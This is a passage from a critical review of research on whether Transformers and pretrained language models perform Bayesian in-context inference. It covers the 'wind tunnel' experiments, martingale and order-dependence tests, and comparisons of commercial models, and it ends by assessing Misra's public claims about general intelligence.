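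The Markov task is easier in one respect than the one Xie and colleagues set, because the prompt gives the process and only its current state is unknown. Xie and colleagues' networks had to infer which Markov process had produced the prompt. The task here is filtering, which means updating probabilities for a hidden quantity when the kind of process is given. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not show general model selection, which would mean inferring the kind of process from the data.

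### Four architectures

Successful training should produce a close match, since any cross-entropy loss above the minimum equals the average KL divergence from the posterior predictive. The experiments therefore test whether a particular network can reach that minimum, which depends on its architecture.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the Transformer with Mamba, an LSTM and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Mamba and the LSTM both keep a running summary. The LSTM uses the current input and the old summary to determine how much of that summary to keep and what to add, while Mamba uses only the current input. The MLP has neither attention nor a running summary, and received the whole context at once. Agarwal and colleagues also added a recall task, in which the network receives 16 pairs of cues and targets and must return the target for a given cue.

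| Network | Bijections, error in bits | Markov models, error in bits | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | at chance |

They conclude that Bayesian inference needs up to three abilities: accumulating evidence, carrying beliefs forward as the hidden state changes, and looking up earlier items by content. On their account, Transformers have all three, Mamba has the first two, LSTMs have only the first, and MLPs have none.

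The Markov column is hard to interpret because Mamba's lead over the Transformer depends on which Transformer is used. The one in the comparison has an error of 0.049, about 650 times the 0.000075 reported for the other Transformer on the same task. Agarwal and colleagues call the weaker Transformer a smaller, "parameter-matched" model, but both Transformers have about 2.7 million parameters, while Mamba has 3.77 million and the LSTM 4.77 million. They describe the better Transformer only as "task-optimized".

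The LSTM's failure is also surprising because LSTMs beat Transformers on Xie and colleagues' hidden Markov data. One difference is that those networks could store a few fixed processes in their weights, while here the LSTM had to read the numbers defining a new process at the start of every sequence. It may have failed at reading and applying those numbers rather than at carrying beliefs forward. Agarwal and colleagues limit their conclusions to what each design achieved under their training procedure.

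### The proposed mechanism

Agarwal and colleagues propose that the Transformer works in three stages. The first layer gives each possible input its own direction, which creates a "hypothesis frame". The middle layers narrow attention to the hypotheses that are still possible. The last layers represent the remaining uncertainty more precisely.

Some of the evidence comes from ablations, in which removing any one layer raised the error more than tenfold and one attention head in the first layer mattered far more than the others. A separate Markov network trained without attention in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at the training length but 1.79 bits at 50 steps. These results show that the parts matter, and the last one is good evidence that late attention helps with longer sequences. They are weaker evidence of what each layer does, because a tenfold rise from 0.003 bits is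 still only 0.03 bits, and removing a layer from a trained network would probably do some damage under almost any mechanism.

The geometric evidence is weaker. If each input had its own direction, the key vectors should be nearly at right angles, with cosines close to zero. Their average absolute cosine in the bijection network was 0.052, but random vectors in 192 dimensions would average about $\sqrt{2/(192\pi)}$, or 0.058, so the keys are only slightly closer to right angles than random vectors. The paper gives the random average as 0.082, which makes the difference look larger.

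For the last stage, Agarwal and colleagues show that attention outputs come to lie along a curve ordered by the exact entropy. But in the bijection task, the entropy for a new input depends only on how many pairs came before it, so the curve could just as well represent the number of pairs as uncertainty.

### How training changes attention

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, ask how training could build such a mechanism. They analyse a single attention head, whose output at position $i$ is $g_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}v_j$. Here $v_j$ is the value at position $j$, and the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ come from a softmax of the scores $s_{ij}$. Let $u_i$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to $g_i$. Then

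$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}}=\alpha_{ij}\Big(u_i\cdot v_j-\sum_k\alpha_{ik}\,u_i\cdot v_k\Big),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j}=\sum_i\alpha_{ij}u_i.$$

Gradient descent moves against both gradients. A score rises if its value would reduce the loss more than the head's current attention-weighted average. Each value moves in the direction that would reduce the loss, with positions weighted by how much they attend to it. Suppose one position attends equally to the values 1 and −1, and $u=1$, so that a lower output would reduce the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the score of the value 1 falls by 0.05, the score of the value −1 rises by 0.05, and both values fall by 0.05. The value −1, which would reduce the loss more, therefore gains attention and moves to −1.05, which would reduce the loss further.

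These gradients adjust the weights only during training. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the forward pass performs the gradient step while the weights stay fixed. The equations here therefore don't show whether in-context learning is gradient descent.

Agarwal and colleagues compare the two updates with expectation–maximisation (EM), a method for fitting clusters that alternates between assigning data points to clusters by probability and moving each cluster towards its points. They offer this as an interpretation, not a theorem. Oursland (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*, identifies a case where the link is exact. If the training objective is $\log\sum_j\exp(-d_j)$, where $d_j$ is the distance to cluster $j$, its gradient with respect to $d_j$ is minus the posterior probability of that cluster, a classical result called Fisher's identity.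 The softmax in attention is inside the network, not in the objective, so it resembles EM only in form. Oursland also stresses that the identity concerns training and does not explain how a network with frozen weights infers anything from its prompt.

The experiment in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* adds little support for the EM reading. A single attention head was trained to predict a Markov chain with eight symbols, either with one learning rate or with a rate ten times higher for the values, which was meant to imitate EM. After 1,000 steps, the loss was 2.06 with the single rate and 1.97 with the higher rate for the values. Guessing uniformly among eight symbols gives a loss of $\ln 8$, or about 2.08, so the single-rate version had barely begun to learn. The higher rate may have helped only because it sped up learning, not because it imitated EM.

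### Earlier comparisons with exact answers

The wind-tunnel paper claims "the first empirical proof" that neural sequence models can produce exact Bayesian posteriors. It argues that earlier work could not distinguish Bayesian computation from heuristics because nobody knows the true posterior for natural language. This objection does not apply to the many earlier studies that used synthetic tasks. Akyürek and colleagues had already matched networks to the Bayesian mean in regression, and Mikulik and colleagues had compared networks with exact Bayesian answers in 2020.

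In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller and colleagues (2021) trained Transformers to output the posterior predictive, using data drawn from a prior. Panwar and colleagues (2023) found that large enough Transformers often mimic the Bayesian predictor. The closest precedent for the Markov task is Shai and colleagues (2024), who compared a network's internal activations with the exact beliefs about the state of a hidden Markov process. The wind-tunnel paper cites Panwar but not Mikulik, Müller or Shai.

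The claim to be first is therefore too strong, but a narrower one is easier to defend. Shai and colleagues used a single Markov process, while the wind tunnel uses a new process in every sequence. Measuring the error in bits at each position, for four architectures on the same tasks, also seems to be new. Dalal, Misra and Parekh do discuss Müller's approach in a later paper, *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026). They say it aims at accurate predictions on practical problems, whereas wind tunnels test the inference itself.

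In *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (March 2026), Coppola trained a network of about 5,000 parameters on random problems with two unknown yes-or-no variables. The network's probabilities differed from the exact posteriors by 0.00075 on average. Coppola also proved that each layer of a Transformer with sigmoid activations performs one round of belief propagation, an algorithm that passes probabilities between connected variables. Because the proof constructs the network of variables to fit the Transformer, the theorem holds for any weights, including random ones. Like the probability matrix, it therefore can't show that a particular model has learned to infer anything correctly. Coppola does not cite the wind-tunnel papers.

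### When the training tasks are limited

Agarwal and colleagues generated a new matching or Markov model for every training sequence, which rules out memorisation but also hides a known departure from the Bayesian answer.

Suppose a network is trained on flips of only two coins, which land heads 20% and 80% of the time, and is then shown 60 heads in 100 flips. A Bayesian whose prior covers only those coins is almost certain that the flips came from the 80% coin, with odds of $4^{20}$ to 1, and gives heads a probability of 0.8. A Bayesian whose prior covers all biases equally gives 61/102, or 0.60. The first answer gives the lower training loss, since every training sequence comes from one of the two coins. But Raventós and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained on enough different regression tasks depart from the Bayesian answer for their training tasks and generalise to new ones.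 A wind tunnel cannot reveal this departure, because every sequence brings a fresh task. The prior over training tasks is then the same as the prior over all tasks, so both Bayesians give the same answer.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found both kinds of behaviour in a single network. They trained small Transformers on dice, regression and Markov chains. Three common tasks made up 90% of the training sequences, and a varying number of rare tasks made up the rest. The networks stayed close to the Bayesian answer for the training tasks when there were few rare tasks, but moved towards the answer for the whole family of tasks when there were many and training ran long enough. This shift disappeared when Yan and colleagues kept the amount of data per rare task fixed, while making the network wider only delayed it.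 They conclude that the shift is caused by too little data per task, not too little capacity.

Inside the network, each common task had its own direction, or "task vector". The activations were close to a weighted average of these vectors, with weights that followed the exact posterior. Information about unfamiliar tasks lay in a nearly separate set of directions. In the Markov-chain network, suppressing the task-vector directions removed all of the benefit of context on common tasks but only 13% of it on unfamiliar ones. Suppressing the other set removed only 2% of the benefit on common tasks and nearly 100% on unfamiliar ones. These interventions are stronger evidence of an internal posterior than the curves in the wind-tunnel paper, because they show that the network uses these directions.

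### Inferring the kind of rule

Dalal and colleagues studied model selection in July 2026. In their main task, a coin toss decides whether a sequence comes from any one-to-one matching of 16 symbols or from an involution, in which the symbols swap in pairs. If 3 maps to 9 in an involution, 9 must map back to 3. After two unrelated pairs, the exact probability of an involution is 0.55. If the next input is the output of the first pair, the exact probability that the next output completes the swap is 0.58. After one confirmed swap and another unrelated pair, the probability of a second swap is 0.96.

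A Transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned this with an entropy error of 0.011 bits, or 0.009 bits when the symbols were randomly renamed in every sequence. The network also learned to tell involutions from rules in which symbols move in cycles of three, so it can do more than prefer a smaller class to a larger one that contains it. However, the inputs that test for a swap came at regular points in each sequence, and Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that the network might have exploited this.

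Rotations, which add the same number to every symbol and wrap round at 16, gave a different result. The error was 0.12 bits with ordinary numbers, but 1.28 bits when every sequence had new names and a header that gave their order. A Bayesian who could read the header would do equally well with any names. By the paper's formulas, a network that didn't use the rotation rule and only ruled out outputs already taken would also have an error of about 1.28 bits, so this network seems not to have used the rule at all. Increasing its size to 316 million parameters reduced the error only to 1.17 bits.

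The error fell to 0.009 bits when the names were changed once and then kept the same for every sequence, so the difficulty comes from meanings that change between sequences. A separate network learned to read the header perfectly. Another network, which had to use the header to do an addition, reached only 18.6% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

The network failed to learn affine maps, which multiply by one number and add another, even with ordinary numbers. The error was 1.11 bits, and 1.12 bits with 25 million parameters. Dalal and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic is too deep for gradient descent to find, since working out the multiplier requires division. But the network made no visible progress on rotations for 80,000 steps before suddenly learning them, and a curriculum that began with mostly rotations sped this up about fivefold. Dalal and colleagues tried neither the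 curriculum nor longer training on affine maps, so it is unclear whether the network cannot learn them or just needs different training.

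## Tests on pretrained language models and the conclusions drawn from them, 2024 to 2026

Misra and his co-authors could make exact checks of the wind-tunnel networks because they had chosen the prior. Nobody knows the prior of a model trained on web text, so tests of such models look for properties that a Bayesian forecast must have whatever its prior, or use tasks so simple that a standard prior seems a fair guess.

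### Forecasts that should not drift

Suppose all biases of a coin are equally likely at first, and 6 of 10 flips land heads. The Bayesian forecast for heads is then 7/12, or 0.583. Now let the forecaster make up the next flip, using that probability, and treat it as real. A made-up head raises the forecast to 8/13 and a made-up tail lowers it to 7/13. The average is

$$\frac{7}{12}\cdot\frac{8}{13}+\frac{5}{12}\cdot\frac{7}{13}=\frac{7}{12},$$

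the same as before, because a made-up flip carries no information about the coin. A forecaster that moved to 0.7 after a head and 0.5 after a tail would average 0.617. It would lean further towards heads on the strength of its own inventions.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested language models for the martingale property. A model has this property if, given the data so far, its forecast for the next item equals its forecast for any later item. In the paper's example, a company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and asks a language model to fill in the rest. If the model's forecasts drift as it generates patients' results, the answer depends on which patient it fills in first.

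The property applies to exchangeable data, meaning data whose order doesn't matter. Bruno de Finetti proved that a forecaster treats data as exchangeable exactly when it behaves like a Bayesian with a prior over some hidden parameter, such as the coin's bias. A model whose predictions drift on such data is therefore not a Bayesian of this kind.

Falck and colleagues had language models continue lists of random data, many times per list. They used Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4. After 50 coin flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian for another 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures were more frequent over 100 flips. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 drifted clearly within 50 items, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian reference in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4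 also failed when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diseases.

The continuations also show how uncertain a model is about the coin's bias. For a Bayesian, the spread of plausible biases roughly halves whenever the number of flips quadruples. The spread shrank more slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, while the larger GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian, and they have done so for exact inference in these models on data like these. Approximate inference is harder to reject because small errors compound. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each item, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 items and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues kept most continuations short for this reason. The bell-curve failures are therefore better evidence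 than the long runs of coin flips.

The test also assumes that the model treats the list as exchangeable. A reader of web text has some reason to suspect that a list has a pattern or will change partway through, and a Bayesian who gave weight to those possibilities would also fail the test. So would an exact Bayesian filter for a hidden Markov model, because its forecasts should depend on order.

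The paper disputes Bayesian accounts in general and names Xie and colleagues and Akyürek and colleagues among its targets, but not Dalal and Misra. Its argument still counts against Dalal and Misra's Beta calculation for swapped labels, which ignores order, but not against their probability matrix, which allows any forecasts.

### The cost of depending on order

A forecast can pass the martingale test and still depend on the order of the data. For example, suppose the forecast probability of heads starts at 0.5 and moves a tenth of the way towards 1 after each head and towards 0 after each tail. It doesn't drift on average, but it ends at 0.495 after a head then a tail and at 0.505 after a tail then a head.

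Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that pretrained models violate the Bayesian requirements, and ask how much accuracy this costs. Let $b$ be the exact Bayesian forecast, $q_g$ the model's forecast with the examples in order $g$, and $\bar q$ its average forecast over all orders. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_g)=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J\ge 0.$$

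The left side is the average penalty, in bits, for using the model instead of the exact answer. $J$ is the part due to using one arbitrary order. Suppose the right forecast is 0.60 and the model gives 0.55 or 0.65 depending on the order. Its average forecast is then perfect, and $J$ is about 0.008 bits per flip. Exchangeability fails in this example, but the resulting penalty is tiny.

The penalties on simple tasks were also small. After 256 random symbols, the penalty for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B was 0.020 bits with two possible symbols and 0.039 with four. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the penalties were 0.011 and 0.022 bits. Chlon and colleagues first mixed each forecast with 1% of a uniform one to rule out infinite penalties. But after 256 symbols, almost any sensible method gives the same forecast, including reporting the frequencies so far. As Chlon and colleagues acknowledge, these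 figures can't show whether the model is Bayesian.

The comparison is more informative with few examples. After four symbols from a four-symbol alphabet, the 7B model's order-averaged forecast was closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw frequencies by 0.76 bits. But raw frequencies are a weak baseline because they give zero probability to any symbol not yet seen. Adding one to every count fixes this, and the forecast was then about equally close to the adjusted frequencies and the Bayesian answer. This is consistent with the Bayesian reading, since adding one is itself the Bayesian rule for a uniform prior. The test therefore shows that the model gives reasonable probability to unseen symbols, but it doesn't identify the prior.

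The early regression experiments left open whether a model tracks uncertainty as well as the mean. Chlon and colleagues tested this more directly with a regression task, scoring the digits that Qwen2.5-7B predicted after a few pairs of numbers. With four pairs, the model's forecast was 0.77 bits from the full Bayesian answer and 1.43 bits from a least-squares answer that ignored uncertainty about the line. It was closer to the Bayesian answer in 95% of cases. A gap of 0.77 bits is still a poor match, but the model's predictions widened and narrowed roughly in line with the posterior.

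Much of the order dependence comes from the position numbers that a Transformer attaches to its tokens. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the numbering at the start of each example, the variance between orders fell about 21-fold, but the model's predictions became slightly worse. On a task where the first example mattered most, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats.

The benefit of averaging over orders varied widely across practical tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, averaging over 16 orders lowered the loss by only 0.0023 nats from a starting value of 0.72. On questions with up to 60 pieces of evidence in the prompt, averaging lowered the loss by 0.104 nats per token with a Qwen model and 0.010 with a Llama model. The tests still support the claim that some pretrained models forecast nearly as well as a Bayesian on simple, well-specified data. Chlon and colleagues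 themselves reject the claim that the models compute exact posteriors regardless of order.

### Searching open models for an uncertainty axis

In the third paper of Misra's trilogy, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) examined the internals of open models from six families, ranging from Pythia-410M to Mixtral-8×7B. They took the last layer's value vectors at the end of each prompt and found the directions along which these vectors varied most. In small networks, the main direction had tracked the entropy of the forecast, so they looked for a similar "entropy axis" in these models. They also expected the vectors to lie closer to a single line when all the prompts were about mathematics.

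To test whether the models use this axis, they wrote prompts with up to eight labelled words, such as "happy is positive". They compared each model's entropy with that of a Bayesian who starts with a uniform Beta prior and treats the labels as noisy.

| Model | Variance along two main directions, mixed prompts | Same, mathematics prompts | Correlation of main direction with exact entropy | Entropy error, bits |
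|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 48% | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Phi-2 | 61% | 64% | about 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51% | 74% | about 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-410M | 99.7% | 99.9% | about 0.70 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 14% | 39% | 0.03 | 0.59 |

In four of the five models, some direction shifts as labelled examples accumulate. DeepSeek-V2-Lite is the exception, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to its compressed form of attention. But the model also routes tokens through different "expert" subnetworks, and the labelling test included no model with only one of these features, so the test cannot separate their effects.

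The axis performed less well on ordinary prompts. Its correlation with the model's own entropy on mixed prompts was 0.32 for Pythia-410M, 0.34 for Phi-2 and 0.59 for Llama, and it was weaker for all three on mathematics. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of Pythia-410M's variance on mixed prompts that the main direction accounts for, 80% in one place and 12–25% in another.

The entropy errors are large for a question with two answers, where entropy cannot exceed one bit. The paper's comparison suggests that the exact entropy is that of the positive-or-negative answer. If so, a program that ignored the examples and always gave both answers equal probability would have an average error of at most 0.20 bits, even if every label in every prompt agreed. Every model in the table has a larger error than that.

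One of the control experiments also counts against the Bayesian account. When Agarwal and colleagues shuffled the labels among the words in a prompt, the movement along the axis largely disappeared. They take this as confirmation, arguing that shuffling destroys the evidence. But their formula uses only the number of positive and negative labels, which shuffling leaves unchanged, so a Bayesian following it would have behaved exactly as before.

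In the most informative experiment, Agarwal and colleagues removed the axis $u$ from Pythia-410M's value vectors, replacing each vector $v$ with $v-(v\cdot u)u$. Doing this at five layers at once cut the correlation between the axis and entropy from 0.27 to 0.07, but changed the entropy error and the match to the Bayesian answer by less than 1%. Removing random directions improved the match slightly. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects the inference but does not perform it.

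That reading is fair, and it leaves the paper without evidence of a Bayesian mechanism in pretrained models. Yan and colleagues had much clearer results in small networks, where suppressing the task directions removed the benefit of context. Chlon and colleagues also changed the forecasts of a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, by altering its internal activity. They copied part of that activity from a prompt with one set of symbol counts into a prompt with another, which closed 85–88% of the gap between the two forecasts. Copying random parts had almost no effect. The model therefore uses something close to a running count, but this doesn't show that it is Bayesian, because a program that only reported frequencies would need a count too.

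### Commercial models on the swapping task

Dalal and colleagues tested five commercial models on their model-selection task in 2026. In each prompt, they stated that a function matched the numbers 0 to 15 one-to-one, listed up to seven input-output pairs and asked for the next output. They calculated the exact answer by assuming that half of all such functions are involutions, which swap numbers in pairs.

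| Model | Average error in the probability of an involution | Entropy error, bits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 1.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Purpose-trained network | 0.004 | 0.011 |

All five models became less uncertain as they saw more pairs, and their implied probabilities of an involution moved in the right direction. The paper describes GPT-4o as the best of the five and reports a 55-fold gap between it and the purpose-trained network. Claude had a lower entropy error than GPT-4o, but its implied probability of an involution was no better than a guess.

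The size of the gap means little because the entropies are rough estimates, and Dalal and colleagues call the comparison directional rather than exact. OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so they spread the remaining probability evenly. For Claude and Gemini, they drew 20 samples per question. If a model spread its probability evenly over 13 outputs, an entropy estimate from 20 samples would be about half a bit too low on average, which is nearly as large as Claude's entire error.

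The prompts also didn't mention involutions or say that half the functions were involutions. A Bayesian who started with even odds would put the probability of an involution at 0.95 after two unrelated pairs and one confirmed swap. One who started at 1% would reach only 0.15 on the same evidence, and so would score badly on this test despite updating perfectly.

When the models reasoned step by step before answering, accuracy was 9% for GPT-4o, 7.5% for Gemini and 6% for Claude, compared with 6.25% for guessing. GPT-4o's next-token probabilities without this reasoning gave 21.4%. In its written reasoning, GPT-4o correctly ruled out the used outputs but missed the swapping pattern. The test used a single prompt template, and all five models have since been superseded, so the result is weak evidence about current models, many of which have been extensively trained in reasoning.

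A model's stated beliefs may therefore differ from its token probabilities. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for studying sycophancy, tests stated beliefs. It asks a model for the probability of an event before and after giving it some evidence, then compares the second answer with the one Bayes' rule gives when the first is used as the prior. This avoids the problem of an undisclosed prior, but it measures only what the model reports.

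### Misra's conclusions about general intelligence

Misra has drawn much broader conclusions in public. The a16z Show interviewed him in 2025 for an episode titled *Columbia CS Professor: Why LLMs Can't Discover New Science*. In a second interview on the show, in March 2026, the host Martin Casado called the results "perfectly Bayesian", and Misra agreed: "To the digit." Casado is a partner at the investment firm a16z, whose donation paid for the computers that Misra used.

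The phrase suits the wind tunnels reasonably well, but not pretrained models. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly do not claim that pretrained models compute true posteriors for natural language. Misra also cited a Google Research paper on training language models to do Bayesian learning properly as a sign that researchers were starting to accept his view. But if the models needed that training, they presumably weren't doing Bayesian learning properly before.

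In the same interview, Misra named two limitations of language models: their weights are frozen after training, so each conversation starts afresh, and they learn correlations rather than causes. His contrasting example was a person who sees a pen flying towards them, simulates its path and ducks. Misra's test for artificial general intelligence is to train a model on physics from before 1916 or 1911 and see whether it discovers relativity. Einstein published special relativity in 1905, so the test would concern general relativity. Misra predicted that the model would fail, but did not report any attempt to run the test.

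Companies deploy models with frozen weights, and no Bayesian result is needed to show this. If anything, the Bayesian account makes the limitation less serious, because if the prompt holds the evidence, saving the text and supplying it again restores the posterior, at least while the text fits in the context window. a16z's *why we need continual learning* argues that an external memory could count as continual learning even without new weights, though it expresses doubt that this will be enough. Misra used the phrase "hacking together plasticity" for one such arrangement, in which a model kept notes on what it had learned while working on a problem for the mathematician Donald Knuth.

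The claim about causes needs a further premise, that the model has only observational evidence. Suppose A causes B under one hypothesis and B causes A under another, and both predict the same observations. Then more observation won't change a Bayesian's odds between them. But text contains many reports of experiments, which do distinguish such hypotheses, and models that run programs can carry out experiments themselves. The wind tunnels contain no interventions, so they don't test the claim.

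Misra also contrasts finding statistical patterns with finding a short program that generates the data. His example is the digits of pi, which look random although a short program produces them. Bayesian inference does not rule out finding the program. If the hypothesis "these are the digits of pi" has a prior of one in a million and the hypothesis that the digits are random has the rest, each matching digit multiplies the odds in favor of pi by ten. The two hypotheses are about equally likely after six digits, and the odds favor pi by about 1,000 to 1 after nine.

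By the same arithmetic, a Bayesian model trained mostly on texts asserting X will still come to favour Y if Y has a nonzero prior and the evidence for it is strong enough. Casado had suggested, and Misra accepted, that such a model would always say X whatever the evidence. Misra's limit therefore depends on new theories lying outside the model's hypothesis space. That may be true of relativity, but he has not shown it, and Garg and colleagues' networks generalised well beyond the tasks in their training data.

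The forum objections to the word "Bayesian" do not affect Misra's claims about discovery. In the March interview, he said Knuth's problem supported those claims because the model had found solutions for particular cases and Knuth had to supply the general proof.

A general proof that a model finds alone does not meet the relativity test either, because a proof within accepted mathematics is not a new theory of space and time. Misra could also say, as he did of Knuth's problem, that the training data already covered the relevant mathematics well. But he could say that of almost any proof, and he has not said how to tell beforehand which discoveries count as new connections and which need a new representation.
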